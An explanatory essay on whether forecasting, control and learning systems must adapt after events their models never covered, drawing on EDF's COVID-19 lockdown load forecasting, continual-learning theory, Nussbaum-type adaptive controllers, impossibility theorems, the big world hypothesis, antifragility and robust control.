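# Must a system adapt to survive events its model never covered?

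## What fixed, adaptive and unmodelled mean

Forecasting programs, autopilots, robots and chatbots each run on a model, which is a description, in equations or stored numbers, of how some part of the world behaves. People build the model from past data or known physics, check it, and put it into service. Something may then happen that the model never covered. Engineers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the system must then correct itself or whether a good enough design can cope unchanged. The dispute is old. According to *Adaptive stabilization* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, research on self-adjusting controllers began in earnest in the early 1950s because aircraft had come to fly over such a range of speeds and altitudes that the controller had to change with the conditions.

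### A forecaster meets a lockdown

The French electricity company EDF needs to know tomorrow's demand to plan today's production. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) describe a model of the type EDF relies on in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. For each half-hour of the day, the model adds up the separate effects of the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and the demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted these effects to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Those years supply the training distribution, which is the spread of situations, and of demand in each, that the model's numbers reflect.

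Obst and colleagues count Monday 16 March 2020 as the first day of the French lockdown. (The order took effect at midday on the 17th, but people had already changed their habits.) The model's inputs for that day were the weekday, the date, some temperatures and two past demand figures, none of which showed that the day was unusual. But nonessential businesses were closing, and the daily demand curve was beginning to look like a Saturday's. The average error, normally around 1 percent, was around 5 percent for the first few weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts themselves.

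This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* separates three kinds, described here with x for the inputs and y for the outcome. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation P(y | x) stays the same, as when a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. In label shift, the mix of outcomes P(y) changes while each outcome still produces the same inputs, as when a disease becomes more common but keeps its symptoms. In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which differs between parts of the United States.

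The lockdown caused mostly concept shift, because demand was now lower for the same weekday and temperature. By the next day it also caused covariate shift, because the previous day's unusual demand had become one of the model's inputs.

Concept shift is especially hard to detect because the inputs may not change. In the textbook's extreme case, every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs, but the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, nobody could distinguish this from no change at all. A demand forecaster can detect concept shift more easily, because the true figure arrives soon after the forecast and can be compared with it.

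Three kinds are too few for systems that act as well as predict. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the starting state, the observation of it, how the system's policy turns into action, the environment's response, and the reward. It also classifies changes by when they happen (between training and use, during use, or both) and measures immediate damage separately from later recovery. In its tests on small grid worlds, the ranking of the learning algorithms varied with which part had changed. So calling a system "robust to distribution shift" conveys very little without specifying which part changed and when.

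### When an event counts as unmodelled

The French model can represent a once-in-thirty-years cold spell because it has a temperature effect, and the cold spell is an extreme value of temperature. It can also represent a very cold Sunday just after the clocks change, even if the record contains no such day, because it has a term for each of those conditions and adds them up. That forecast could be poor if cold and Sundays combine in a way that addition misses. The model does not represent a lockdown, because no term in the equation stands for whether workplaces are open.

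The equation ends in a random noise term with a bell-shaped distribution, so it gives every demand figure some probability, even those of March 2020. Those figures are out-of-distribution because the training distribution makes them very improbable. Calling the event behind them unmodelled is a stronger claim, because it means the event lay outside every possibility that the design represents. The model could account for it only as a series of extremely improbable random errors.

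Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, make a similar distinction for financial crises, based on whether the model still holds afterwards. After a "known known", the model and its parameters hold. After a "known unknown", the model holds but its parameters need serious recalibration. After an "unknown unknown", the model turns out to have been missing or wrong in some critical way. Adjusting parameters is the natural response to a known unknown, but it may do little after an unknown unknown, where the right parameter does not exist.

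Whether an event counts as unmodelled depends on whose model is used. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme surprises, holds that whether an event is one depends on the observer. On his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for many people but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft object that policymakers need a definition that does not vary from one observer to the next. They count an event as a black swan if it overturns the common understanding, even if somebody had thought of it. Labels do vary in practice, and different writers have called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, a grey swan and, in Taleb's case, a white one. But Barth and Schreft's definition replaces the single observer with the prevailing model, so the label still depends on a model.

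For a deployed system the reference point is easier to find, because it is the design. Italy locked down on 9 March, a week before France, so people at EDF could see the event coming. Obst and colleagues even used the Italian demand data to adjust a French model in advance. The event was still unmodelled in the software. Obst and colleagues also built a version in which the strength of each effect may drift over time. That version can represent a lockdown, though crudely, by treating the sudden drop in demand as a large drift, so whether an event is unmodelled depends on the model.

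Some of the theory does not clearly separate unmodelled events from rare ones. In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) study mobile networks that have to survive disasters nobody anticipated. They represent such a disaster as a change of state with a probability below some tiny ε, then let ε shrink to zero. They defend this by arguing that an unanticipated event that is not rare can essentially be anticipated. That seems right for designers who can watch for a while, but it is less convincing for a first occurrence. A new law that shuts the shops every Sunday would apply every week, but the model would still not include it.

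### Four levels of correction

A fixed rule gives the same output for the same present input, whatever happened before. A rule with memory has parameters that never change, but its output depends on what it has observed so far. A parameter update changes the stored numbers that define the rule, such as the weights of a neural network. In outside correction, people or another system repairs, retrains or replaces the system. "Adaptive correction" covers any change in behaviour after deployment in response to errors or observations, whether through memory, parameter updates or outside correction.

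| Level | Familiar case | In the French demand forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C | The summed effects, with their coefficients frozen |
| Rule with memory | A language model with frozen weights and a long context | The same sum, plus a short-term correction computed from recent errors |
| Parameter update | A model that a scheduled program retrains every night | A filter that rescales the effects after each new observation |
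| Outside correction | A product recall | Experts who change the forecast themselves |

The thermostat is on the lowest level even though it responds to the room all day. It uses feedback, meaning that it chooses its next action from an observed result, but its rule for choosing stays the same. In the lecture *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) describes an adaptive controller as an ordinary feedback loop plus a second loop that adjusts the first loop's parameters. A thermostat has only the ordinary loop. Åström also distinguishes adaptation from gain scheduling, in which a controller's settings follow a direct measurement of the surroundings. By the definitions above, a controller that looks up its settings from a measured altitude is still a fixed rule if the altitude counts as part of the present input.

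That proviso makes some other systems hard to classify. A language model's context is the text it can take into account at once. If a user corrects a mistake early in a conversation, the model's later answers may change even though its weights don't, which makes it a rule with memory. But if the whole conversation counts as the present input, the same model is a fixed rule. The French forecaster is ambiguous in the same way, since yesterday's demand is history supplied as an input.

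Nightly retraining can fall on either of two levels, depending on what starts it. If a program starts it automatically as part of the system's own operation, the system updates its own parameters. If an engineer notices that accuracy has dropped and orders a retrain, the correction comes from outside, though the resulting parameters might be identical. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed systems which learn from rewards should never stop learning. They concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning, but object that humans usually decide when it happens, so performance declines until someone intervenes, jumps, and then declines again. Their preferred example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and goes from deployment through data collection to the next update in one and a half to two hours.

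When a manufacturer recalls a faulty heater, the heater itself does not adapt. It stays as faulty as before until someone collects it. The manufacturer and its heaters, taken together, have corrected an error, so whether "the system" has done so depends on whether we define it to include the manufacturer.

### Every adaptive method is also a fixed procedure

The filter in the French case works as follows. The model multiplies each of its frozen effects by a number that starts from past data. After each observation, the method computes

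new multipliers = old multipliers + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

where the gain comes from a second formula that weighs the uncertainty in the multipliers against the noise in the data. The multipliers move every day, but the two formulas do not. Unroll them and the forecast for any day is a fixed function of the starting values and of everything the system has received since. The same record, run through twice, gives the same forecasts twice.

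In one variant, Obst and colleagues sharply raised the permitted drift at the date of the lockdown, so that the multipliers could change a lot at once. The method then adjusts itself, but only after people have specified that a break occurred and when.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities over actions, whether or not it learns. To describe an agent as learning, we name a set of simpler rules (a "basis") and treat the agent as switching among them. The paper proves that any agent in any environment has infinitely many such descriptions. An agent that never settles on one member of the set is a continual learner relative to that set.

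In an experiment by Abel and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid that has ten hidden versions, each with its own best route. At every step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the version switches, and the agent observes its position but not the version. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a method that keeps running estimates of the reward each action leads to. One kept correcting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other shrank its corrections towards zero. Over 250 runs, the constant-rate form earned more reward. If the set of available rules contains only those that map a position to an action, no single rule can be best and the best agent must keep switching forever. But if the set also contains a rule with memory that uses recent rewards to work out which version is active, and nothing available does better, an agent can settle on that rule and stop switching. Abel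 and colleagues prove that, outside one special case, every problem that requires endless learning relative to one set of rules does not require it relative to some other set.

Abel and colleagues think this does not make the distinction empty, because limits on memory and computing power decide which rules a designer can build, so the set is not arbitrary. That seems fair, but it means anyone using the distinction has to state the set. The question "Can a fixed model cope?" has different answers if the coefficients stay fixed, if only the updating formula does, and if the system includes the experts at EDF. Control engineers have faced this problem for decades. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes adaptive stabilisation as a single feedback system that steadies every process in some class, and adds that a precise, universal definition of adaptive control remains elusive.

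### Better, necessary, sufficient

People who argue for adaptation tend to switch between three claims. The first is that adaptation is better on average, meaning that the adaptive method has lower expected error over a stated range of conditions. The second is that adaptation is necessary for a stated goal, so no rule without it reaches that goal. The third is that adaptation is sufficient, so a given adaptive method reaches the goal.

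These claims need different evidence. The grid experiment's measurements support the first. Necessity is a claim about every possible fixed rule, so the failure of one fixed model cannot establish it. That takes a proof, which will hold only for its stated assumptions and goal. Whether a system needs to adapt can depend on the goal. On the French figures, a forecaster that had to stay near 1 percent average error needed some correction in March 2020, but one that only had to stay under 10 percent did not.

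Behdin and colleagues blur the difference between learning being better and learning being necessary. They accept that a fixed policy suffices where the best policy is within reach, and cite a checkers program that has provably solved the game. They call continual learning a requirement for systems that cannot reach the best policy but still receive a trustworthy reward signal. Their argument is that a system that ignores the signal performs worse than it could, which makes learning necessary only if the goal is the best attainable performance. They partly concede this in a footnote, where they say an agent may count as settled if it stays close to some policy, because real deployments have acceptable ranges of performance.

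Matthiesen and colleagues distinguish whether adaptation is necessary from whether it is sufficient. They conclude that a network built on statistical machine learning must keep learning in use to survive unanticipated disasters, though they assume from the start that performance will degrade considerably if the network carries on as before. They also find that current continual learning methods can deal with such events only to a limited extent, partly because a system that experiments in order to learn will make mistakes, and mistakes are particularly harmful during a disaster. Åström's lecture describes an X-15 rocket plane that crashed in November 1967 while flying with an adaptive autopilot. The autopilot did adapt, but its logic did not raise the gain fast enough.

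## The view that no fixed model is enough

The simplest argument that a deployed system must keep correcting itself requires almost no mathematics. It concerns identification, the task of using data to work out which of several possible worlds is the actual one.

### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose two worlds, A and B, match on every case in the training data but differ on some new input. The designers receive the same data in both worlds, so they build the same predictor. If that predictor is a fixed rule, it gives the same answer for the new input in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. An intermediate prediction can reduce the largest possible error but can't eliminate it. If the true value is 0 in A and 1 in B, a prediction of p misses by p in A and by 1 − p in B, and one of those is at least a half. A larger model doesn't help, and neither does more data from before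 the event, as long as A and B match on that data too.

The French electricity forecaster faced this problem in March 2020. Closing workplaces might cut demand, or people at home might use as much extra power as the workplaces saved. The training data fit both possibilities because they contain no mass closure. A frozen model has to make the same forecast for the first day of lockdown whichever is true. The demand figure for that day is then evidence for one of them, and a system that can use it may forecast the next day better.

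Adaptation therefore does not help with the first error. When the new input arrives, an adaptive system has received the same information in A and B, so it gives the same answer in both, just as a fixed predictor would. Adaptation can help only if the system survives that error.

How much adaptation helps depends on how many worlds remain possible. Suppose the designers can list N possible worlds, including the actual one, and every question has a yes-or-no answer in each world. The halving algorithm, a standard method in learning theory, predicts the answer that is true in most of the remaining worlds, then removes every world whose answer differs from the actual one. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining worlds, so the algorithm makes at most log₂N mistakes, which means no more than nine for a thousand worlds. A fixed rule could be wrong every time. But the guarantee holds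 only if the actual world is on the list, and an unmodelled event is by definition one that the design left out. If the actual world is missing, the algorithm may remove every candidate and have nothing left to predict with.

The argument also requires that both worlds are real possibilities, that the system receives the true outcome, and that the difference between the worlds lasts long enough to be worth learning. That difference has to be larger than the user can tolerate, since otherwise a fixed forecast halfway between the two worlds is good enough in both.

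### A controller that does not know which way to push

A controller's outputs affect what it observes next, so it can run experiments. Take a system whose deviation x from its target doubles at every step if nobody intervenes:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b·u(t)

Here u is the control input, and b is either +1 or −1. The designer does not know which, like a driver who does not know whether turning the wheel left steers the car left or right.

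The obvious controller pushes in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, with a constant gain k. The deviation is then multiplied by 2 − bk at each step. If b is +1, it shrinks only when |2 − k| is below 1, so k must lie between 1 and 3. If b is −1, it shrinks only when |2 + k| is below 1, so k must lie between −3 and −1. No constant k meets both conditions. Since |2 − k| and |2 + k| always add up to at least 4, the deviation at least doubles for one of the two values of b, whatever k is. Leaving the controller off (k = 0) exactly doubles it for both values, so no constant gain does better in the worst case.

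A rule with memory can solve the problem in two steps. Starting from x = 1, the controller first applies a small test push, u = 0.5. The next deviation is 2.5 if b is +1 and 1.5 if b is −1, which is enough to determine b. The controller then applies u = −2bx, which brings x to zero in either case. The test push is a guess, and if b is +1 it makes the deviation larger than it would be with no push.

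The controller can bring x to zero without learning b, using a rule that depends only on the current value of x. The rule applies u = −2x when |x| is at least 1 and below 4, and u = +2x when |x| is at least 4 and below 16. The sign keeps alternating with each further factor of four, upwards and downwards. A push in the right direction brings x to zero at once. A push in the wrong direction multiplies x by four, which moves it into the next band, where the rule pushes the other way. This is a fixed rule by the definition in the previous section, and it works because the larger deviation records the failed attempt.

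The controller does not even need the observation to choose the direction. It could follow a clock, applying −2x at even steps and +2x at odd steps, and one of the two pushes would be right. In *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation*, Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum (1985) showed that controllers that repeat a schedule like this outperform controllers that do not vary over time on a large class of discrete-time robustness problems.

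| Rule | What sets the direction of the push | Deviation if b = +1 | Deviation if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain, k = 2 | Nothing, it never changes | 1, 0 | 1, 4, 16, 64, … |
| Test push, then correction | Memory of the test | 1, 2.5, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| Size bands | Present size of x | 1, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| Alternating push | Clock | 1, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |

The example proves only that constant gains fail, not that all fixed rules do. Learning b still helps. If a disturbance of size up to w hits the system at every step, the alternating controller can let the deviation reach 5w repeatedly, while a controller that knows b keeps it within w. In the terms of the previous section, learning is better here but not necessary for stability. Learning also carries a risk, because if b flips after the controller has learned it and stopped updating its estimate, each push quadruples the deviation,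 whereas the alternating controller would recover from a single flip.

### Nussbaum's search for the right sign

In continuous time the state can't jump from one band to the next, so the size-band rule no longer works. Let dx/dt = ax + bu, where a is positive and b is again either 1 or −1, but unknown. No continuous rule u = f(x), which uses neither memory nor a clock, can bring x to zero in both worlds. At any positive x, the rate of change is ax + f(x) in one world and ax − f(x) in the other. These add up to 2ax, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive, and in that world a system that starts at that x never moves towards zero.

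In 1983 the control theorist A. Stephen Morse conjectured that even a smooth adaptive controller could not stabilise every system of this kind. Roger Nussbaum, in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983), refuted him the same year. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, work through a simple controller of Nussbaum's type:

u = N(k)·x, dk/dt = x², with N(k) = k² cos k

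The number k never decreases, and it rises whenever x is not zero. As k rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. While N(k) has the wrong sign, x grows, so k rises faster and N(k) moves towards the other sign. Once N(k) has the right sign and is large enough, x shrinks. If x shrinks fast enough, k levels off before the sign changes again.

The proof that k must eventually come to rest is short. The rate of change of x² is 2(a + bN(k))x², and x² is the rate of change of k. Integrating from the starting values x₀ and k₀ gives

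x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) + 2b × (area under N from k₀ to k)

If k grew without limit, dividing both sides by k − k₀ would send the first term on the right to zero and leave the second at 2a. The third would be 2b times the average value of N, which swings to arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k grows. So the right-hand side would be negative at some point, whatever the sign of b. But the left-hand side can't be negative, because it is a square divided by a positive number. So k stays bounded, and Berger and colleagues show that x then goes to zero.

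The controller never estimates b. It tries gains in a fixed order until x stops growing, and x can become very large during the search. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a related controller, based on a method by Bengt Mårtensson, on a system with a = 1 and b = −1. The output rose from 1 to a peak of 300,000 before it fell. The theorem allows such a peak, since it guarantees only that x stays finite and eventually reaches zero.

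Measurement noise causes a different problem. Because dk/dt is a square, it can't be negative, so steady noise increases k even when x is near zero, and eventually N(k) changes sign again. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) found that arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances at the input have the same effect, and that the output then bursts, meaning it stays quiet for a time and then suddenly shoots up. When they replaced dk/dt = x² with dk/dt = x, which lets k fall as well as rise, even a disturbance of 1000 cos 10t only marginally affected the output. They also found that fast, large variations in the growth rate a did not produce large outputs, so whether such a controller is robust depends on the kind of disturbance.

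Engineers can reduce these problems by accepting a less exact result or by making stronger assumptions about the system. Berger and colleagues describe a version that stops adjusting k whenever the output is within a chosen distance of the target. It then tolerates bounded disturbances, but the output only approaches that range and may not reach the target. Fu and Barmish instead assume that the system's parameters lie within known bounds and that its complexity has a known limit. A finite list of gains then covers every possible system. Their adaptive controller tries these gains in turn, switching to the next if the output isn't decaying quickly enough. They prove that it switches only a finite number of times, after which the gain stays constant and the state decays exponentially.

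Nussbaum's controller can handle an unknown sign because its designers knew that the sign was unknown. It has more trouble with possibilities they left out. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) recounts how Georgiou and Smith showed that the controller is not robust to fast dynamics missing from the model, such as a short lag between a command and its effect. *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes how poorly the approach can perform if the sign changes during operation. It also discusses an alternative that continually probes the system by adding a fast oscillation to the control input, and keeps moving towards whatever lowers a running measure of the error. As a result, it keeps working even if the sign changes repeatedly.

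The need for a search also depends on the goal. If the output starts inside a band of constant width and only has to stay there, a continuous rule without memory can handle both signs of b. Berger and colleagues' funnel controller computes its gain from how close the output is to the edge. As the output approaches the edge, the gain swings through ever larger positive and negative values, so for either sign of b, at some point before the edge the push is inward and strong enough to keep the output inside. To bring the output all the way to zero, the band has to narrow over time, and the rule then needs a clock. All this assumes there is no limit on how hard the controller can push, but real motors and valves have limits.

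Not every system has a single right direction for feedback. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, constructed a nonlinear system in which the effect of the input reverses repeatedly as the input gets larger. The same time-varying feedback law drives the system's state to zero with either sign. They accept that the example may look artificial, and it shows only that the assumption of a single direction can fail.

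### Impossibility theorems that apply to adaptive rules too

The no-free-lunch theorems look like a much stronger version of the identification argument. David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) compares learning methods by their error on inputs absent from the training data. In the simplest case, there are finitely many inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and every possible assignment of labels counts equally. Every learning method, even one that fits the training data perfectly, then has an average error of one half on the unseen inputs, the same as a coin toss.

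This does defeat any claim that one fixed predictor is best in every world. But it defeats adaptation just as thoroughly. Take three unseen inputs, which have eight possible sets of labels. A fixed predictor makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Now let an adaptive method see each true label before it predicts the next. After the first label, four of the eight sets remain, and two of these give the second input a 0 while the other two give it a 1. The method has learned the first label and still knows nothing about the second, so it also makes 1.5 mistakes on average. (If the same input came back, remembering its label would help, but the theorem counts only new inputs.)

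In the identification argument, one observation was enough to reveal the answers to all later questions, because there were only two possible worlds and each fixed those answers. Wolpert's average includes so many worlds that an observation carries no information about any other input. Adaptation can therefore beat a fixed rule only with an assumption that connects what the system sees after the event to what it will face next. The no-free-lunch theorems cover the case without such an assumption, so they give no reason to prefer adaptation.

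Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and colleagues proved a more specific set of results in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Their learner receives labelled examples from the training conditions and unlabelled examples from the conditions of use. This is the position of a system that sees the new inputs but never learns the right answers. They considered three assumptions that might make success possible:

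- The two sets of inputs look alike to the class of predictors under consideration.
- Some single predictor in that class does well in both conditions.
- The relation between inputs and labels is the same in both, which is the covariate shift assumption.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two do not guarantee success, however the learner uses the unlabelled data.

A small example shows why the covariate shift assumption alone offers so little protection. The training inputs are the even-numbered points on a line, all labelled 1, and the inputs met in use are the odd-numbered points between them, all labelled 0. No point has two different labels, so the assumption holds. If the available predictors can only split the line at one place, they can barely separate the two sets. A predictor that outputs 1 everywhere is then perfect in training and always wrong in use. A few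 labelled odd points would expose the problem, but more unlabelled ones would not.

The result counts against systems that try to adapt from inputs alone, which is the usual form of test-time adaptation. It does not cover a forecaster that learns the true demand a day later. There is also an awkward companion result for advocates of adaptation. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that, for any predictor in the class,

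error in use ≤ error in training conditions + ½d + λ

where d measures how well the class can tell the two sets of inputs apart, and λ is the lowest combined error that one predictor can achieve over both conditions. These two terms correspond to the first two assumptions in the list. When both are small, a predictor that did well in training also does well in use without changing at all. So the assumptions that guarantee success to a system adapting from unlabelled data give much the same guarantee to a frozen one.

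The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a related argument in *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963). He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a single correct rule for learning from experience. A simplified version starts with any computable rule that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. If we run the rule at each step and write down the opposite of its prediction, we get a sequence that the rule always predicts wrongly. But the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it, so some other computable rule predicts it perfectly. Therefore, no single computable rule can learn every computable pattern.

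Putnam's construction works on rules that see every outcome and can revise their predictions after each one. If the rule always predicts 0, the construction produces endless 1s. If the rule starts with 0 and then predicts the previous outcome, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The adaptive rule is always wrong on this second sequence, while the fixed rule "always 0" is right half the time. Putnam's argument rules out a universal learner, as Wolpert's does on average, but it can't show that adaptive rules predict better than fixed ones.

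### A world bigger than the agent

The arguments so far involve a world that changes or that the designers did not fully know. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a reason to keep learning even in a world that never changes. An agent may be so much smaller than its world that it can't store the best fixed solution. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), such an agent should instead keep updating an approximate solution as it gains experience, which Sutton and colleagues call tracking.

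An agent walks down a very long corridor whose walls are black for 100 steps, white for the next 100, and so on. At each step it predicts the colour ahead, with 0 for black and 1 for white, but it can store only one number and has no information about its position. The best fixed number is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. If the agent instead replaces its number with the last colour it saw, it is wrong only when the colour changes, once every 100 steps, so its average squared error is 0.01. Updating cuts the error by a factor of 25 even though the corridor itself never changes.

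This conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's storage and input are limited. An agent that knew its position and had room for the pattern could predict every colour without updating. More generally, under Abel and colleagues' theorem, whether an agent needs to keep learning forever depends on which rules are available. The second assumption is that nearby experiences resemble each other. If the colours came in random order, copying the last one would be wrong half the time, giving a squared error of 0.5, twice that of the fixed guess.

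Researchers have tried to state the hypothesis mathematically. Some place an explicit limit on the agent, such as how much information it can hold. *The World Is Bigger!* instead treats the agent as part of its environment, which then necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it. This guarantees that the world is bigger than the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent benefits from updating. A thermostat is also part of a vastly larger world, and it can regulate a room for decades without learning anything because its job depends on very little of that world.

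So the hypothesis is a claim about which tasks are common, and it needs evidence from realistic ones. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) share the view that a small agent has to keep taking in useful information and discarding the rest. But they argue that the field still lacks a good way to test the hypothesis, because existing test environments have unnatural distribution shifts and fail to represent a small agent in a big world.

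### Antifragility

In the most ambitious version of this view, systems should improve when something goes wrong. Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that passing a fixed set of tests before release gives false confidence, and that developers should keep exposing systems to controlled stress after release, mostly in simulations or other small-scale settings where failures are recoverable. Part of their evidence is that users often find new ways around language models' safeguards within days of each update.

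In their formal argument, Jin and Lee compare the real environment with a perceived one. Both have the same states and actions, but the perceived one has distorted probabilities and rewards. For example, a rare disaster may appear almost impossible or less harmful than it is. The robustness gap is the value lost in the real environment by following the policy that is best in the perceived one instead of the policy that is actually best. Jin and Lee adapt a theorem from earlier work by Lee and others to show that, with at least three states and at least two time steps, one can construct a distorted model whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality.

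A second result puts a lower bound on the gap. Suppose the chosen policy is worth 10 in the model but 2 in reality, while the best policy is worth 9 in both. The model overvalues the chosen policy by 8, and that policy's apparent lead over the best one is 1, so the gap is at least 8 − 1 = 7. In general, the gap is at least the error about the chosen policy, minus its apparent lead over the best policy, minus any error about the best policy.

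Jin and Lee conclude from these results that black swan events are inevitable in complex systems, but they prove less than that. The first theorem shows that a disastrous distortion can exist, not that every model has one. The second assumes a large error about the chosen policy and derives a large gap from it. The setup also excludes the hardest kind of surprise, an event missing from the model. Because the real and perceived environments share the same states, the model already includes the disaster but gives it the wrong weight. The French forecaster's model did not include a lockdown at all, so there was no weight to correct.

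Another problem is that a system can meet the proposed definition of antifragility without learning anything. Under that definition, a system is antifragile if its average gap over time, measured against a comparison model that may itself change, goes down. Suppose a temporary shock makes a frozen system fail badly in its first period, and the system performs perfectly once the shock has passed. Its average gap is the initial loss divided by the number of periods, so the gap falls steadily and the system counts as antifragile.

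The learner in their scheme also includes more than the deployed system. A fast loop improves the policy within the current model, and in a slow loop a community of researchers and developers revises the model itself to account for new attacks and failures. Much of this slow loop is what this report calls outside correction. They would prefer the cycle to become faster and more automatic, but much of what they ask for could be satisfied by a frozen model whose makers keep attacking it in a laboratory and releasing better versions.

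Jin and Lee acknowledge that no method can guarantee a gap of zero when the environment shifts unpredictably, and that adapting on the fly only partly solves this. An adversary may also change tactics faster than the slow loop can follow. They call designing methods that reliably shrink the gap an open problem. They present antifragility as an addition to conventional robustness, and accept that robustness alone may be enough in highly stable, predictable environments.

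## The view that a well-built fixed design can be enough

A sea wall that can hold back five metres of water works whether a storm or an earthquake raised the sea. Its designers had to estimate how high the water could get, but they did not need to list the causes. Defenders of fixed designs argue similarly that a controller or predictor can survive an event nobody foresaw if the event's effect stays within a limit the designers allowed for, or if the event leaves intact some structure the design relies on. They can accept that a fixed rule will be wrong in at least one of two worlds that have the same past but then diverge, because the error may be small enough to tolerate.

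### A guarantee over a whole set of systems

Robust control, a branch of control engineering that took shape from the late 1970s, states this idea as theorems. The designer starts with a nominal model, a best guess at how the system behaves, and adds a set of allowed deviations from it. *Robust Event-Based Control* (2022) gives two common forms for the real system, P + Δ and (1 + Δ)P, where P is the nominal model and Δ is the deviation. The designer then looks for one controller that works for every Δ up to a stated size.

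The basic tool is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, with size measured here by the root-mean-square value over time. Suppose the nominal system and its controller together have gain γ₁, the deviation has gain γ₂, and each is stable on its own. The whole loop is then stable if

γ₁γ₂ < 1

A disturbance that travels once round the loop comes back smaller than it left, so its echoes add up to a finite total.

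Take a system with error y, control input u and disturbance d:

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t) + d(t)

The rule u = −0.3y turns this into y(t+1) = 0.2y(t) + d(t). A single push of size 1 leaves errors of 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, which add up to the loop's gain, 1.25. The theorem therefore allows any deviation with a gain below 1/1.25 = 0.8. The deviation could be a delayed after-effect, a friction that comes and goes, or something nobody has thought of. If its gain is at most 0.4 and the disturbance has an average size of 10, the average error Y can't exceed 1.25 × (10 + 0.4Y), so Y is at most 25.

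The condition may be too cautious for any one deviation. If the real system adds −y at each step, the deviation has a gain of 1 and fails the condition, but the error still shrinks by a fifth each time. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) explains that the condition is nevertheless exact for the whole set of deviations. In this example, a deviation that adds 0.8y is just large enough to keep the error from dying away.

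### Cancelling a disturbance of unknown size

A bounded error may still be large. If d stays at 10, the rule u = −0.3y leaves a lasting error of 12.5, because 12.5 = 0.2 × 12.5 + 10. With no control at all, the error would be 20. The more general rule u = −ky leaves an error of 10/(0.5 + k), which shrinks as k grows, but the loop stops being stable when k reaches 1.5, so the error always stays above 5. The designer could remove the error by subtracting 10 from u, but only by knowing that d is 10.

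Integral control removes the error without that knowledge. The controller keeps a running sum S of all earlier errors and applies

u = −0.3y − 0.2S

| Step | Error without the sum | Error with the sum | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 22 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 40.1 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 50.6 |

As long as the error is positive, S grows and the controller pushes harder. The system can settle only when the error is zero, which requires 0.2S to equal d. So S ends up at 50 in this case, and would end up at −35 if d were −7. The controller doesn't need an accurate model. It still brings the error to zero if the true value of the coefficient 0.5 is anywhere between −0.8 and 1.1. With that coefficient at 0.5, it also works if u has any positive effect up to 7.5 times as strong as the designers assumed.

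This tolerance ends at zero. If the sign of u's effect flips, a growing error makes the controller push harder, each push adds to the error, and the error is soon growing by about 36 percent per step. Without the sum S, which removes constant disturbances, the rule has a large lasting error of 50 after a flip but stays stable. Reducing the weight on S doesn't help, because any positive weight makes the loop unstable once the sign has flipped.

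### The internal model principle

The running sum works because it can produce a constant push. Once the errors stop, S stays where it is and keeps cancelling d. The running sum can't fully cancel a disturbance that rises by 1 at every step, because S would have to grow by 5 per step, which requires a lasting error of 5. A controller that also keeps a running sum of S can remove that error if its weights are suitable. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, the controller needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

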